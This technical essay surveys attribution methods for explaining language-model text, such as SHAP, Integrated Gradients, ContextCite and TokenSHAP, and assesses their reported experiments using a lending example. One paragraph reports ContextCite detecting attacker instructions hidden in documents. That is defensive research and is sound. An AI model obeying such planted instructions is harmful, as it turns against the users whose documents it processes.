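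Much stronger language models are now available and might guess better, but they still couldn't determine a lender's reasons from a borrower's file and predicted risk, because two lenders' models can give the same prediction while relying on different features. The language model would have to choose reasons that are plausible for lenders in general, while American law requires the factors that this lender actually scored. A stronger model could also make the wrong reasons more convincing. If it could run the lender's model, it could compute SHAP scores itself, but the reasons would then come from SHAP.

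It is therefore safer to give the language model the scores and restrict it to describing them. The lender's software can check that each factor in the letter is on the list and has the right sign.

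## What is being explained when a model writes text

A language model that turns SHAP scores into a letter only describes another model's decision. If the lender has the language model assess the applicant, the language model's text needs explaining. The lender has to choose a number that represents the text before computing any scores.

### One text, many predictions

The log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

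$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *yₜ* is the token at position *t* and *T* is the number of tokens. Each generated token is the output in its own term of the sum and an input in every later term.

Explaining a single generated token poses no new problem. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out that at each step a language model is a classifier whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary. Given the prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?", one model gives "No" a probability of about 36%, and SHAP can divide the log-probability of "No" among the prompt's eight tokens. SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation* does this for several of the most likely next words, treating each as a separate class. But a six-token answer to the same prompt takes six predictions, which gives 48 scores, one for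 each pair of prompt token and answer token.

The scores for different tokens can look very different. Suppose the model reads a file with late payments and writes "This applicant is a high risk". An analyst deletes the late payments from the file, leaves the sentence unchanged and computes how likely each word is now. With invented numbers:

| Words | Probability with late payments | Probability without them | Change in log-probability |
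|---|---|---|---|
| "This applicant is a" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| "high" | 0.70 | 0.20 | +1.25 |
| "risk" | 0.95 | 0.94 | +0.01 |

The late payments have almost no effect on "risk" once the model has written "high". Their influence is almost entirely on "high", so an analyst who explained only the last word would miss it.

### Five possible explained quantities

The analyst can choose among at least five quantities, which answer different questions:

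| Explained quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The next token, with credit for both the prompt and the earlier output | What made this word likely at this point? |
| One token, with the earlier output held fixed | Which parts of the prompt made this word likely, given the words before it? |
| The whole text, held fixed | Which parts of the prompt made this exact wording likely? |
| The similarity of newly generated texts to the original | Which parts of the prompt does the model need to give roughly the same answer? |
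| A property of the text, such as refusing a request | Which parts of the prompt make the model refuse? |

Captum, an open-source attribution library, holds the whole output text fixed. The user supplies this text or lets the model write it, by default up to 25 tokens with no random sampling. Captum then alters the prompt repeatedly and adds up the log-probabilities of the same output tokens each time. *DeltaTrace* (2026) also scores a stored response, which can include both the model's reasoning and its answer.

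The fixed text needn't be text the model would write. In SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs*, the prompt is "I know many people who are Russian." and the user supplies the continuation "They love their vodka!" The word "Russian" scores +2.65 for "vodka", −0.49 for "They" and between −0.09 and +0.18 for each of the other tokens. Its total for the sentence is +2.23. The whole prompt raises the probability of "vodka" at that point about tenfold, but only from roughly 0.01% to 0.1%. The score is evidence of an association in the model, and a user could easily mistake it for a sign that the model tends to write such sentences.

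Holding the text fixed also makes the explanation depend on the exact wording. Without the late payments, the lender's model might have given the same verdict in different words, such as "This person is unlikely to repay". The original sentence would then be much less likely, and the late payments would get credit for a choice of words.

Generating a new text for each altered prompt avoids this problem, but the analyst then has to turn the new text into a number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls a function that does this a "scalarizer". One of its scalarizers measures how similar the new text is to the original, and another uses a separate model to estimate whether one text implies the other. These work even with commercial models that return only text. In tests on summarization and question answering, some of them gave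 explanations close to those based on log-probabilities, depending on the model and the task. However, participants in the paper's user study considered some explanations more faithful than others that automatic tests had rated similarly.

The substitution can also change the result considerably. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* explains the summary of a news story about the "New Welsh Rugby Union chairman" in two ways. With the model's own probabilities, the passage with the highest score for the word "New" is about the chairman replacing his predecessor (+1.06). When SHAP generates new summaries and estimates the probabilities from them, the highest-scoring passage is about players joining a French club (+0.33). The two parts of that passage score close to zero with the model's own probabilities. This is one word in one summary, but it shows that the estimated probabilities can't always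 replace the model's own.

If the lender cares only about the verdict, it can explain a property of the text. Let *s*(*y*) be 1 if the text *y* recommends rejection and 0 otherwise. The explained quantity is then the probability that the model recommends rejection:

$$E[s(Y) \mid x] = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, s(y)$$

The sum covers every text the model could write, so nobody can compute it exactly. The lender has to estimate it from a sample of texts and needs a reliable way to tell which of them recommend rejection, because any bias in that judgement becomes part of the explanation.

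### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen lists five choices that an analyst must state before attribution scores for generated text have a definite meaning, and calls the full set an Attribution Contract. The choices are which output to explain, which model score to divide, which features can receive credit, what process generates the text, and what to hold fixed. A token held fixed keeps its actual value while the method alters other parts of the input, so it still affects the output but gets no credit.

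Nguyen illustrates this with the translation of "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If any earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because these words help determine what can come next in French. If the analyst holds "Le chien est" fixed and gives credit only to the prompt, most of it goes to "black". Both results are correct. The analyst can also explain the whole French sentence, again giving credit only to the prompt.

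To measure how much these choices matter, Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. The explained quantity was the logit of each answer token, and everything before that token could receive credit. Ignoring signs, the credit divided as follows:

| Part of the input | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| Template tokens, which mark where each part of the conversation begins | 36% |
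| The model's own earlier words | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt, which holds general instructions | 10% |

Much of the template's share went to the input's first token, which often receives a lot of attention in language models even though it has no content.

A user who sees how much credit goes to the model's own words may conclude that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The conclusion is wrong because the earlier words depend on the prompt. In the loan example, "high" would get most of the credit for "risk", but the model wrote "high" because of the late payments.

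Misreading an attribution can lead a developer to the wrong fix. Suppose a model adds a false fact to a summary, and the attribution method gives most of the credit for the false word to the words just before it. The developer might conclude that the source document played no part and change how the model chooses its tokens. To find out whether a passage in the document led to the false word, the developer has to hold the earlier part of the summary fixed and divide the credit among the parts of the document. This still misses any influence the document had through the earlier words of the summary, and tracing that influence requires other methods.

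Changing a single choice also reordered the prompt tokens. Nguyen compared the rankings before and after each change:

| Change | Rank correlation | Average overlap of the top five prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the log-probability instead of the logit | 0.57 | 60% |
| Explain the probability instead of the logit | 0.62 | 54% |
| Explain the probability instead of the log-probability | 0.47 | 43% |
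| Hold the earlier output fixed instead of letting it receive credit | 0.63 | 56% |

Integrated Gradients can rank features very differently for a token's probability and its log-probability, even though one always rises with the other. At any single point, the two gradients rank the features identically, because the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a path from the baseline to the actual input. Multiplying by the probability gives little weight to stretches of the path where the token is very unlikely, while an explanation of the log-probability counts them in full.

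The logit differs from both because it does not depend on the scores of the competing tokens. If a word in the prompt raised every logit by the same amount, it would receive a positive attribution for the logit even though no probability changed.

These measurements come from one attribution method and one small model. The shares probably depend on the length of the output. Towards the end of a two-page assessment, the input contains far more of the model's own words than it does in a 16-token answer, so their share could be much larger.

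### When the scores don't add up

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, a common design in which some layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. As Integrated Gradients moves the input from the baseline to its actual value, the router switches experts and the output can jump, which causes the same problem for the method as the jumps of a decision tree.

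For example, if a function is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second half, its gradient is zero on both halves. The Integrated Gradients attributions then sum to 0, although the output has risen by 1.

Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change. Over 60 questions, the median gap was 56% with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so taking more steps didn't reliably help. Nguyen then kept the experts fixed along the whole path, using the ones selected for the actual input. The gap fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. The same code gave almost exact results on a linear model, which makes a programming error unlikely.

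However, when the choice of experts is forced, the scores explain a model whose routing can't respond to the prompt. If a word matters mainly because it sends the text to a different expert, its score leaves out that effect.

Nguyen concludes that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to Integrated Gradients on this model, because the method isn't complete there. This is correct, but a method that fails a premise of the theorem can still be no better than guessing. The exception also doesn't help users of SHAP, because exact Shapley values don't use gradients and remain complete however much the output jumps.

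Even so, the rankings from Integrated Gradients contained useful information. When Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores, the model's output fell faster than with random removal for 91% of the answer tokens. Adding tokens back in that order beat a random order for 78%. These tests depend only on the order of the tokens, so scores can miss much of the total and still do well if they put the important tokens first. The size of the gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did. But a random order is easy to beat, so Nguyen goes too far in saying the tests show that the rankings are correct.

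A test of this kind has to measure the same quantity that the scores explain. If the scores explain the probability of a fixed text, the tester should alter the prompt and recompute that probability rather than generate a new text.

### Diffusion language models

A common type of diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over many steps, in any order rather than from left to right, so there is no single next token to explain. Nguyen uses the prompt "The capital of France is" to separate three questions: what led to a particular half-finished state, which step fixed the answer as "Paris", and which words of the prompt explain the final answer.

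According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the mask token is a natural baseline for attribution in models trained with one, because they learn to treat it as a position with no information. Left-to-right models have no such token, and an all-zero baseline is an input they never encountered in training.

Nguyen also found that the completeness gap on a diffusion model, Steerling-8B, generally shrank with more steps, from 26% with 128 steps to 18% with 256. But the two models differ in size and training data as well as in how they generate text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Nguyen works at Guide Labs, which built Steerling.

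In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) adapt Integrated Gradients to score the prompt at each layer and each step. They tested the method on a 355-million-parameter model, which is small by current standards. The scores summed to within 1% of the expected total in a check that used 1,000 points along the path, but the experiments used only 12.

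In one experiment, the model had to follow a chain of facts to choose between two answers. The credit fell on the correct chain almost as heavily when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. As with the chest X-rays, an explanation that highlights the right evidence therefore doesn't indicate that the answer is right.

### The same prompt, a different text

Random token sampling doesn't affect the score of a fixed text, because the software can calculate the text's probability without sampling. But when an analyst generates a new text for each set of features, the value function becomes random.

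Naudot and colleagues studied this with prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. They removed symptoms, ran the model again and measured how similar the new answer was to the original. They show that if the software runs the model again each time it needs a value, the Shapley values may no longer add up to the correct total.

An example with two symptoms, fever and cough, shows why. The value for "fever alone" is added to the fever score and subtracted from the cough score, each time with a weight of one half, so the two terms normally cancel when the scores are summed. But if one run gives a similarity of 0.8 and the other gives 0.6, half of the difference remains and the total is off by 0.1.

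The remedy is to run the model once for each set of symptoms and store the result. The scores then add up exactly, and the calculation takes fewer runs. But Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model look less random than it is in use, because each stored value comes from a single run.

Storing results also doesn't prevent an irrelevant feature from getting a nonzero score by chance. Naudot and colleagues count the dummy axiom as satisfied, but they apply it only to the measured results. If the model's answers are random, the results for "fever" and "fever and rash" may differ even when the rash has no influence, because they come from separate runs.

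Averaging many runs for each set reduces this noise. Naudot and colleagues note that averaging alone doesn't make the scores add up, but that they do add up if the software stores one average per set and uses it throughout. Reducing the noise enough can take many runs. If the lender's model recommends rejection about half the time, the rate in 100 assessments has a typical error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a typical error of 7. If a sentence in the file changes the rate by 5 points, that effect would be hard to detect from a single comparison of this size.

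Naudot and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini with little randomness in their experiment. The scores from stored answers stayed close to those from fresh runs, whatever the number of symptoms. The fresh runs were the standard of comparison, but their scores were random too, so the experiment shows that the two methods agree but not that either is accurate.

### Why this word rather than another?

Naming an alternative can make the question more definite. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary attribution typically gives the most credit to "from", because a verb ending in "-ing" has to follow it. This explains the verb's form but not why the model wrote this particular verb. When Yin and Neubig ask why the model wrote "barking" rather than "crying", the credit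 goes to "dog". When the alternative is "walking", it goes to "stop".

The method explains the difference between the model's scores for the two words. If *q* is the model's score, *a* the word it wrote, *b* the alternative and *x₋ᵢ* the prompt without token *i*, the simplest version gives token *i* the score

$$\bigl[q(a \mid x) - q(b \mid x)\bigr] - \bigl[q(a \mid x_{-i}) - q(b \mid x_{-i})\bigr]$$

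When an attribution explains why a model wrote "high" rather than "low", anything that helps both words equally cancels out. An instruction to state the level of risk makes both words more likely, so it may get a lot of credit for "high" but none for "high" rather than "low".

Explaining the difference between two tokens also removes the choice between logits and log-probabilities, one of the choices that reordered Nguyen's rankings. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token. Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels this term, so explaining the difference in logits or in log-probabilities gives the same scores.

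Yin and Neubig tested the method on sentences where a grammatical rule determines which earlier word should matter. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Contrastive scores generally picked out the right word better than ordinary ones, which didn't always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the important word was further from the word being predicted.

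The explanations helped people only a little. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had considered more likely. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. With two kinds of attribution, their accuracy was 64.0% and 63.1% for the ordinary versions, and 65.6% and 64.6% for the contrastive versions. On the half of the examples where GPT-2 was wrong, their accuracy was close to chance with every kind of explanation.

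Choosing the alternative is easy when the researcher writes the sentences. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to choose one for 926 failures of small language models on standard tests. They looked for the earliest wrong token and a replacement that would steer the model back towards a correct answer, and they required the model to have clearly favoured the wrong token. They found such a pair in 41% of the mathematics failures, but in only 17% to 21% of those in coding, instruction following and AI agent tasks.

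When Tan and colleagues had a pair, they could often infer from the scores what had likely gone wrong. In one case, a model wrote a comma after the user had told it not to use any. The word "commas" in the prompt did not count against the comma, while in a larger model it clearly did. Tan and colleagues judged that the scores for the prompt alone revealed the problem in most of the pairs outside mathematics. Those judgements came from people reading attribution maps, so some of the explanations may be plausible without being faithful.

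Many of the errors in mathematics remained unexplained. When calculating 1.0175 to the 20th power, one model correctly began with 1.4, then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Attribution scores for the prompt can't show where the multiplication went wrong.

The contrast can also be between whole answers. In their experiment with chains of facts, Aswal and Hudelot compared the correct answer with the same sentence with the wrong option substituted. The lender could compare "This applicant is a high risk" with "This applicant is a low risk", which is close to asking a classifier to choose between two labels. This works when the two sentences differ only in the respect that matters. A suitable alternative is harder to find for a two-page assessment, or for an argument that goes wrong through several small errors that add up rather than through a single token.

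## Which parts of a prompt can receive credit, and at what cost

After choosing a number to explain, the analyst has to divide the prompt into features. A loan table already has columns, but the analyst can split a prompt into tokens, phrases, sentences or whole documents. Smaller features locate an influence more precisely, but they take more computation to score, and removing them is more likely to damage the surrounding text.

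### Words, sentences and documents

Suppose a prompt asks a language model whether to approve a loan, and includes the sentence "The applicant did not default." Removing "did" leaves broken English. Removing "not" leaves a correct sentence with the opposite meaning. With invented numbers:

| Version of the sentence | Probability that the model recommends approval |
|---|---|
| "The applicant did not default." | 0.80 |
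| "The applicant did default." | 0.10 |
| No sentence at all | 0.50 |

If a feature's score is the drop in probability when it is removed, "not" scores 0.70 and the sentence containing it scores only 0.30. This is because removing the word puts a false statement in the file, while removing the sentence only leaves information out. Shapley values for single words have a similar problem, since they average over fragments such as "applicant not".

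Removing whole sentences does less damage, but it can still change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the middle sentence is removed, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* replaces tokens instead of removing them, swapping each one for tokens that a language model represents similarly. This usually keeps the grammar intact, but it measures how much the answer depends on the exact choice of word. If "never" replaces "not", the answer may hardly change, even though it depends on the negation.

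Readers may not need phrase-level scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners about explanations of news summaries and found no significant preference between scores for sentences alone and scores that also covered phrases.

### Two documents with the same fact

Suppose a credit report and a bank's letter both state that the applicant missed two payments. The model recommends rejection with a probability of 0.8 if it sees either document or both, and 0.2 if it sees neither. Removing only one document doesn't change the probability, so each scores zero by that method, although together they raise it by 0.6. Shapley's rule averages over the two orders in which the documents can be added. Whichever is added first contributes 0.6 and the other contributes nothing, so each scores 0.3. These scores are a better account, but they don't show that either document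 would have been enough.

The shares also depend on how the prompt is divided into units. If the credit report mentions the missed payments in two sentences and the letter in one, and any one of them is enough, each sentence gets a Shapley value of 0.2. The report gets 0.4 in total and the letter 0.2, whereas each would get 0.3 if whole documents were the units. The Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for grouped features, divides the credit among the documents first and then within each one. It gives 0.15 to each sentence in the report and 0.3 to the one in the letter.

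### The cost of a long prompt

A prompt of 1,000 tokens might contain 30 sentences. These are the approximate numbers of model runs for three ways of scoring it:

| Procedure | Tokens as features | Sentences as features |
|---|---|---|
| Try every subset | 10³⁰¹ | 1.07 billion |
| Sample 100 orders of features | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| Remove one feature at a time | 1,000 | 30 |

Running the model on all 1.07 billion subsets of sentences would take 34 years at one run per second. Removing one feature at a time (leave-one-out) is feasible but misses facts that the prompt states more than once. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation further by running a smaller model in place of the one being explained, though the smaller the substitute, the less its scores match the original model's.

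The amount of computation each run needs also varies. If the analyst can read the model's probabilities, the software can score a fixed answer in a single pass. Otherwise the model has to write a new answer, token by token, for every altered prompt.

### Comparing new answers with the original

TokenSHAP (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) needs only the text the model outputs. The model first answers the full prompt. The software then removes each token in turn and tries a random sample of other combinations. The model answers each shortened prompt, and the software measures how similar each new answer is to the original by the words they share, giving more weight to rare words. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent, and the software then rescales the scores.

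Every sampled combination counts equally in this score, so despite the name it isn't quite the Shapley value, which gives the same total weight to each size of combination.

In Horovicz and Goldshmidt's tests, random combinations clearly improved on single removals only when the sample covered about 40% of all possible combinations. That takes about 400 runs for a prompt of ten tokens and about 430 million for a prompt of 30 sentences. With long prompts, users therefore practically have to rely mostly on single removals, which rank the features exactly as leave-one-out does.

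Horovicz and Goldshmidt also inserted random words into prompts and measured how much more importance the original words received than the inserted ones. The difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when the language model Llama 3 rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no difference, so about half of TokenSHAP's result may come from chance or the design of the test.

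*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adapts TokenSHAP to programming in a method called FeatureSHAP. A language model splits a request for code into meaningful parts, such as the main task and a constraint on the output. If the prompt is itself code, a parser splits it into statements. A prompt of 200 tokens might become eight parts, which have only 256 subsets. FeatureSHAP removes parts, runs the model being explained again and compares the results. For code, the comparison covers wording, syntax and how data moves through the program.

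FeatureSHAP was tested on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and on the closed model GPT-4.1-nano. An irrelevant part from another task, such as an instruction about binary search, was inserted into each prompt, and only cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same were kept. On average, FeatureSHAP gave the irrelevant part between 0.9% and 3.5% of the credit, compared with 15% to 19% for random scores. But the irrelevant part can apparently be identified without knowing anything about the model under test. GPT-5-mini, which read the prompt and output without running that model, gave the part only 1.4% to 3.1% and did better than FeatureSHAP in three of eight comparisons.

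The test was also easier because the selected cases were ones where adding the irrelevant part left the output unchanged, so removing only that part must also leave it unchanged. The paper mentions exact Shapley values for up to 12 features, but also a sampling setting that, in TokenSHAP, removes only one feature at a time. If the experiment used that setting, low scores for the irrelevant part were almost guaranteed.

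Vitale and colleagues also report that 37 practitioners found the explanations helpful. The practitioners rated six examples and were asked, among other things, whether the highlighted parts seemed the most important to them. That question measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Fitting a short list of sources

ContextCite addresses the narrower question of which parts of the supplied documents led the model to write a given statement. These are not necessarily the parts that support the statement. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence led to the statement even though no sentence supports it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the parts "sources" and mostly use individual sentences as sources.

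The software makes 32 shortened versions of the documents, keeping or removing each sentence at random with equal probability. For each version *i*, it computes the probability *pᵢ* of the original statement and converts it to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model. It then chooses a constant *b* and weights *w* that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{32}\Bigl(\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - b - \sum_j w_j v_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

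Here *vᵢⱼ* is 1 if version *i* contains sentence *j* and 0 if not. The last term penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. The remaining weights are the scores.

In one example, the documents had 98 sentences. Normally, 32 measurements are too few to estimate a weight for each sentence, but the method works because few sentences matter, only two in this example. The number of measurements it needs grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to tokens.

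Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples each of questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. They removed the top-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's log-probability fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, the model's attention weights, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. Leave-one-out needed about five times as many runs on the Wikipedia articles, which averaged 166 sentences. Attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. Replacing ContextCite's equal weighting with Kernel SHAP's weights identified sentences with less influence, especially with few runs. Using single words as sources made the scores worse at predicting the effect of removals.

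ContextCite can also find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. In two small test sets on Phi-3-mini, it ranked the hidden text first for 90% of hand-written attacks and 85% of computer-optimised ones. On Llama-3-8B, it did so for 90 of 91 attacks. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article, and ContextCite gave the most credit to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. Phi-3-mini refused even without the attack, so the attribution was probably right.

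Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sources repeat the same information. If ten sentences state the same fact, a random version has a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving out all ten. A set of 32 versions will probably include no such case, and all ten sentences may score about zero. They suggest setting aside some versions to check the model's predictions, but a small check would probably miss the problem because it is also unlikely to include a version without all ten.

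*TokenShapley* (2025) assigns credit to tokens in a document without rerunning the model on altered text. It stores the model's internal state just before each token. For a given word of the answer, it finds the stored states most similar to the model's state when it wrote that word, and uses Shapley values to credit those followed by the same word. This can identify a single name or number, but similarity doesn't show that the answer would change if the credited passage were removed.

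### From coarse units to fine ones

TextGenSHAP (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023), designed for long documents, avoids scoring every word by first finding the passages that matter. It scores whole documents, then the sentences in the high-scoring documents, then the words in the high-scoring sentences. It treats the parts of the prompt as voters and the possible answers as candidates. A part's score measures how much its presence raises an answer's probability, averaged over combinations of the other parts.

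The software also saves the answers that earlier altered prompts produced. For each new altered prompt, a single pass through the model checks whether it would give one of those answers again, and the model generates a new answer only if it wouldn't. Enouen and colleagues report that their techniques cut the time from hours to minutes for token-level explanations and to seconds for document-level ones. But the techniques require control over how the model runs, which customers of a closed model don't have.

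Monteiro Paes and colleagues' MExGen also goes from coarse to fine and works with closed models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, uses it to score the sentences of a passage, split only the highest-scoring sentence into words, and then score those words along with the remaining sentences. With ten model runs per unit, a 1,000-token prompt with 30 sentences would take 300 runs in the first round and about 620 in the second, compared with 10,000 for scoring every token.

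MExGen offers two main ways to compute the scores. C-LIME fits a linear model to prompts with only a few units removed at a time. L-SHAP averages a unit's contributions over combinations of its near neighbours, leaving the rest of the text in place. L-SHAP therefore can't detect two copies of a fact at opposite ends of a long prompt. If such copies score zero in the first round, they won't be examined in the second.

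Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-ranked tokens, up to 20% of the text, and measured how far the output moved from the original. Higher is better, but only within a row:

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | SHAP's own text method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
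| Longer news summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

SHAP's method forms its own groups of tokens. Leave-one-out, which used MExGen's units, beat it in three of the five rows. Most of MExGen's advantage on DistilBart therefore seems to come from dividing the text sensibly rather than from a better scoring formula.

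### Methods that report joint effects

A list of single scores can't show that two documents duplicate each other, but a joint effect can. Let *a* be +1 if the credit report is present and −1 if it is absent, and let *b* be the same for the bank's letter. The probability of rejection in the earlier example is then

$$0.65 + 0.15a + 0.15b - 0.15ab$$

The negative last term shows that the documents can replace each other. These terms form a Fourier expansion, which has one term for every set of features. *SPEX* (2025) uses a signal-processing technique to find the large terms from a limited number of altered prompts, provided that most terms are close to zero. Shapley values can be calculated from the same terms. Here each document gets twice 0.15, or 0.3.

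*ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that an earlier framework for scoring joint effects could handle only about 20 features, while SPEX can handle around 1,000. That would be enough to score every token of the 1,000-token prompt, but removing single tokens would still damage its sentences.

### Models that return only text

When a closed model returns only text, the analyst has to allow for random variation in its answers. *Visualizing token importance* therefore describes a statistical test that compares many answers to the original prompt with many answers to the same prompt with one token swapped. A token matters if the two groups differ more than the original answers differ among themselves. In a medical example, none of the five top-ranked words had a significant effect.

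The paper also compared the word rankings of seven models and found little agreement. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14. The paper interprets the low agreement as a difference between the models, but if most words have no measurable effect, much of each ranking may be noise.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) collect the target model's answers and use them to train two networks in advance. The first, a small network, learns to tell real pairs of prompts and answers from mismatched ones. The second learns to select prompt sentences so that the selected ones fit a chosen sentence of the answer and the rest fit it badly. Training takes about 20,000 queries to the target model, and later explanations take none. Their sentence-level version of LIME takes 1,000 queries per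 prompt, so the trained networks need fewer queries in total after about 20 prompts.

They tested the methods on biographies that models wrote from supplied facts. For each method, they gave the model only the selected facts, then only the others, and measured how well a target sentence survived. The table gives the first result minus the second. "Meaning" is a separate model's judgement of whether the new biography implies the target sentence, and "wording" uses the probability of the exact sentence:

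| Method of selecting facts | Llama-3.1-8B, meaning | Gemma-2-9B, meaning | Llama-3.1-8B, wording | Gemma-2-9B, wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| The model's own account | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.147 | 0.014 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 | −0.130 |

Rezaee and colleagues conclude that their network outperforms asking each model to score the facts itself. This is true in three columns, but Gemma's own scores give the best result for meaning. Matching words between the facts and the answer takes no queries and gives the best result for wording by a wide margin, probably because the biographies copy many phrases from the facts.

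The measure also favours methods that select more facts. Selecting the entire prompt would score a perfect 1 on wording, so small differences between methods that select different numbers of facts mean little.

### When the prompt is not the source

These methods work best when the answer comes from supplied documents, because the analyst can remove a passage and see whether the statement still appears. Even then, the model may not need the passage. When Rezaee and colleagues removed the facts their network had selected for Llama, the new biographies still scored 0.51 out of 1 for implying the target sentence, compared with 0.62 when Llama saw only those facts. They point out that models can write plausible text from memory.

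A document that supports a statement can therefore score zero because the model already learned the fact in training. A low score doesn't mean the statement is unsupported, so a lender who wants to know whether an assessment agrees with the file has to check separately. The models tested are also far weaker than the best current models, which have learned more and may rely less on the documents for well-known facts.

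In free conversation, an answer often has no clear source in the prompt for an attribution to find. One prompt in Rezaee and colleagues' study asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six", and ended with "Explain like I'm five." GPT-4o-mini answered with an example about cookies and added that the phrase sounds fancier. For one sentence of this answer, the trained network assigned 82% of the credit to the request for a simple explanation, while GPT-4o-mini's own account assigned that request nothing and the question 70%. Both are defensible because the request shaped the style and the question set the topic. But the claim that the phrase sounds fancier came from the model's weights, not from either part of the prompt.

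For free conversation, Rezaee and colleagues only compared methods with one another. The sentence their network ranked highest was among the top choices of other language models 64% to 75% of the time, but this agreement doesn't show that removing the sentence would change the answer.

Rescaling the scores to add up to 100%, as FeatureSHAP does, can hide that a statement has no source in the prompt, because the prompt gets all the credit even for a statement it barely influenced. ContextCite can instead give every source a score of zero. Suppose the lender's model writes that people who change jobs often are more likely to default, but the file contains no evidence for this general claim. The applicant's job history may still rightly get a high score, because it may have prompted the remark.

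## Crediting the steps of a model's own reasoning

Many language models now work through a problem in intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Much of the prompt's influence on the answer then passes through this trace. Suppose the lender's model first writes "The applicant has missed several payments" and later recommends rejection. The recommendation may depend mostly on that sentence, which may in turn depend mostly on the file. An analyst who counts only the file's direct effect on the recommendation will underestimate the file's influence. An analyst who sees most of the credit go to the trace may commit the fallacy Nguyen describes and conclude that the file hardly mattered.

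### Passing credit back to the prompt

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose CAGE, a method that traces credit back through the generated text. It applies an ordinary attribution method to each piece of generated text, and both the prompt and earlier output can receive credit. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then passes any credit given to generated text back to whatever that text depended on.

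In the lender's case, let P1 be the applicant's file and P2 the instruction to end with a recommendation. The model writes G1, the sentence about missed payments, and then G2, the recommendation. With invented direct scores:

| Text being explained | Credit to P1 | Credit to P2 | Credit to G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| G2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

By direct credit alone, the instruction mattered more to the recommendation than the file did. CAGE divides G1's 0.7 between the two in the same proportions as G1's own credit, so the file gets 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and the instruction gets 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27.

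For a longer trace, let *A* be the full table of direct scores, written as a square matrix, and *I* the identity matrix. The total credit is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

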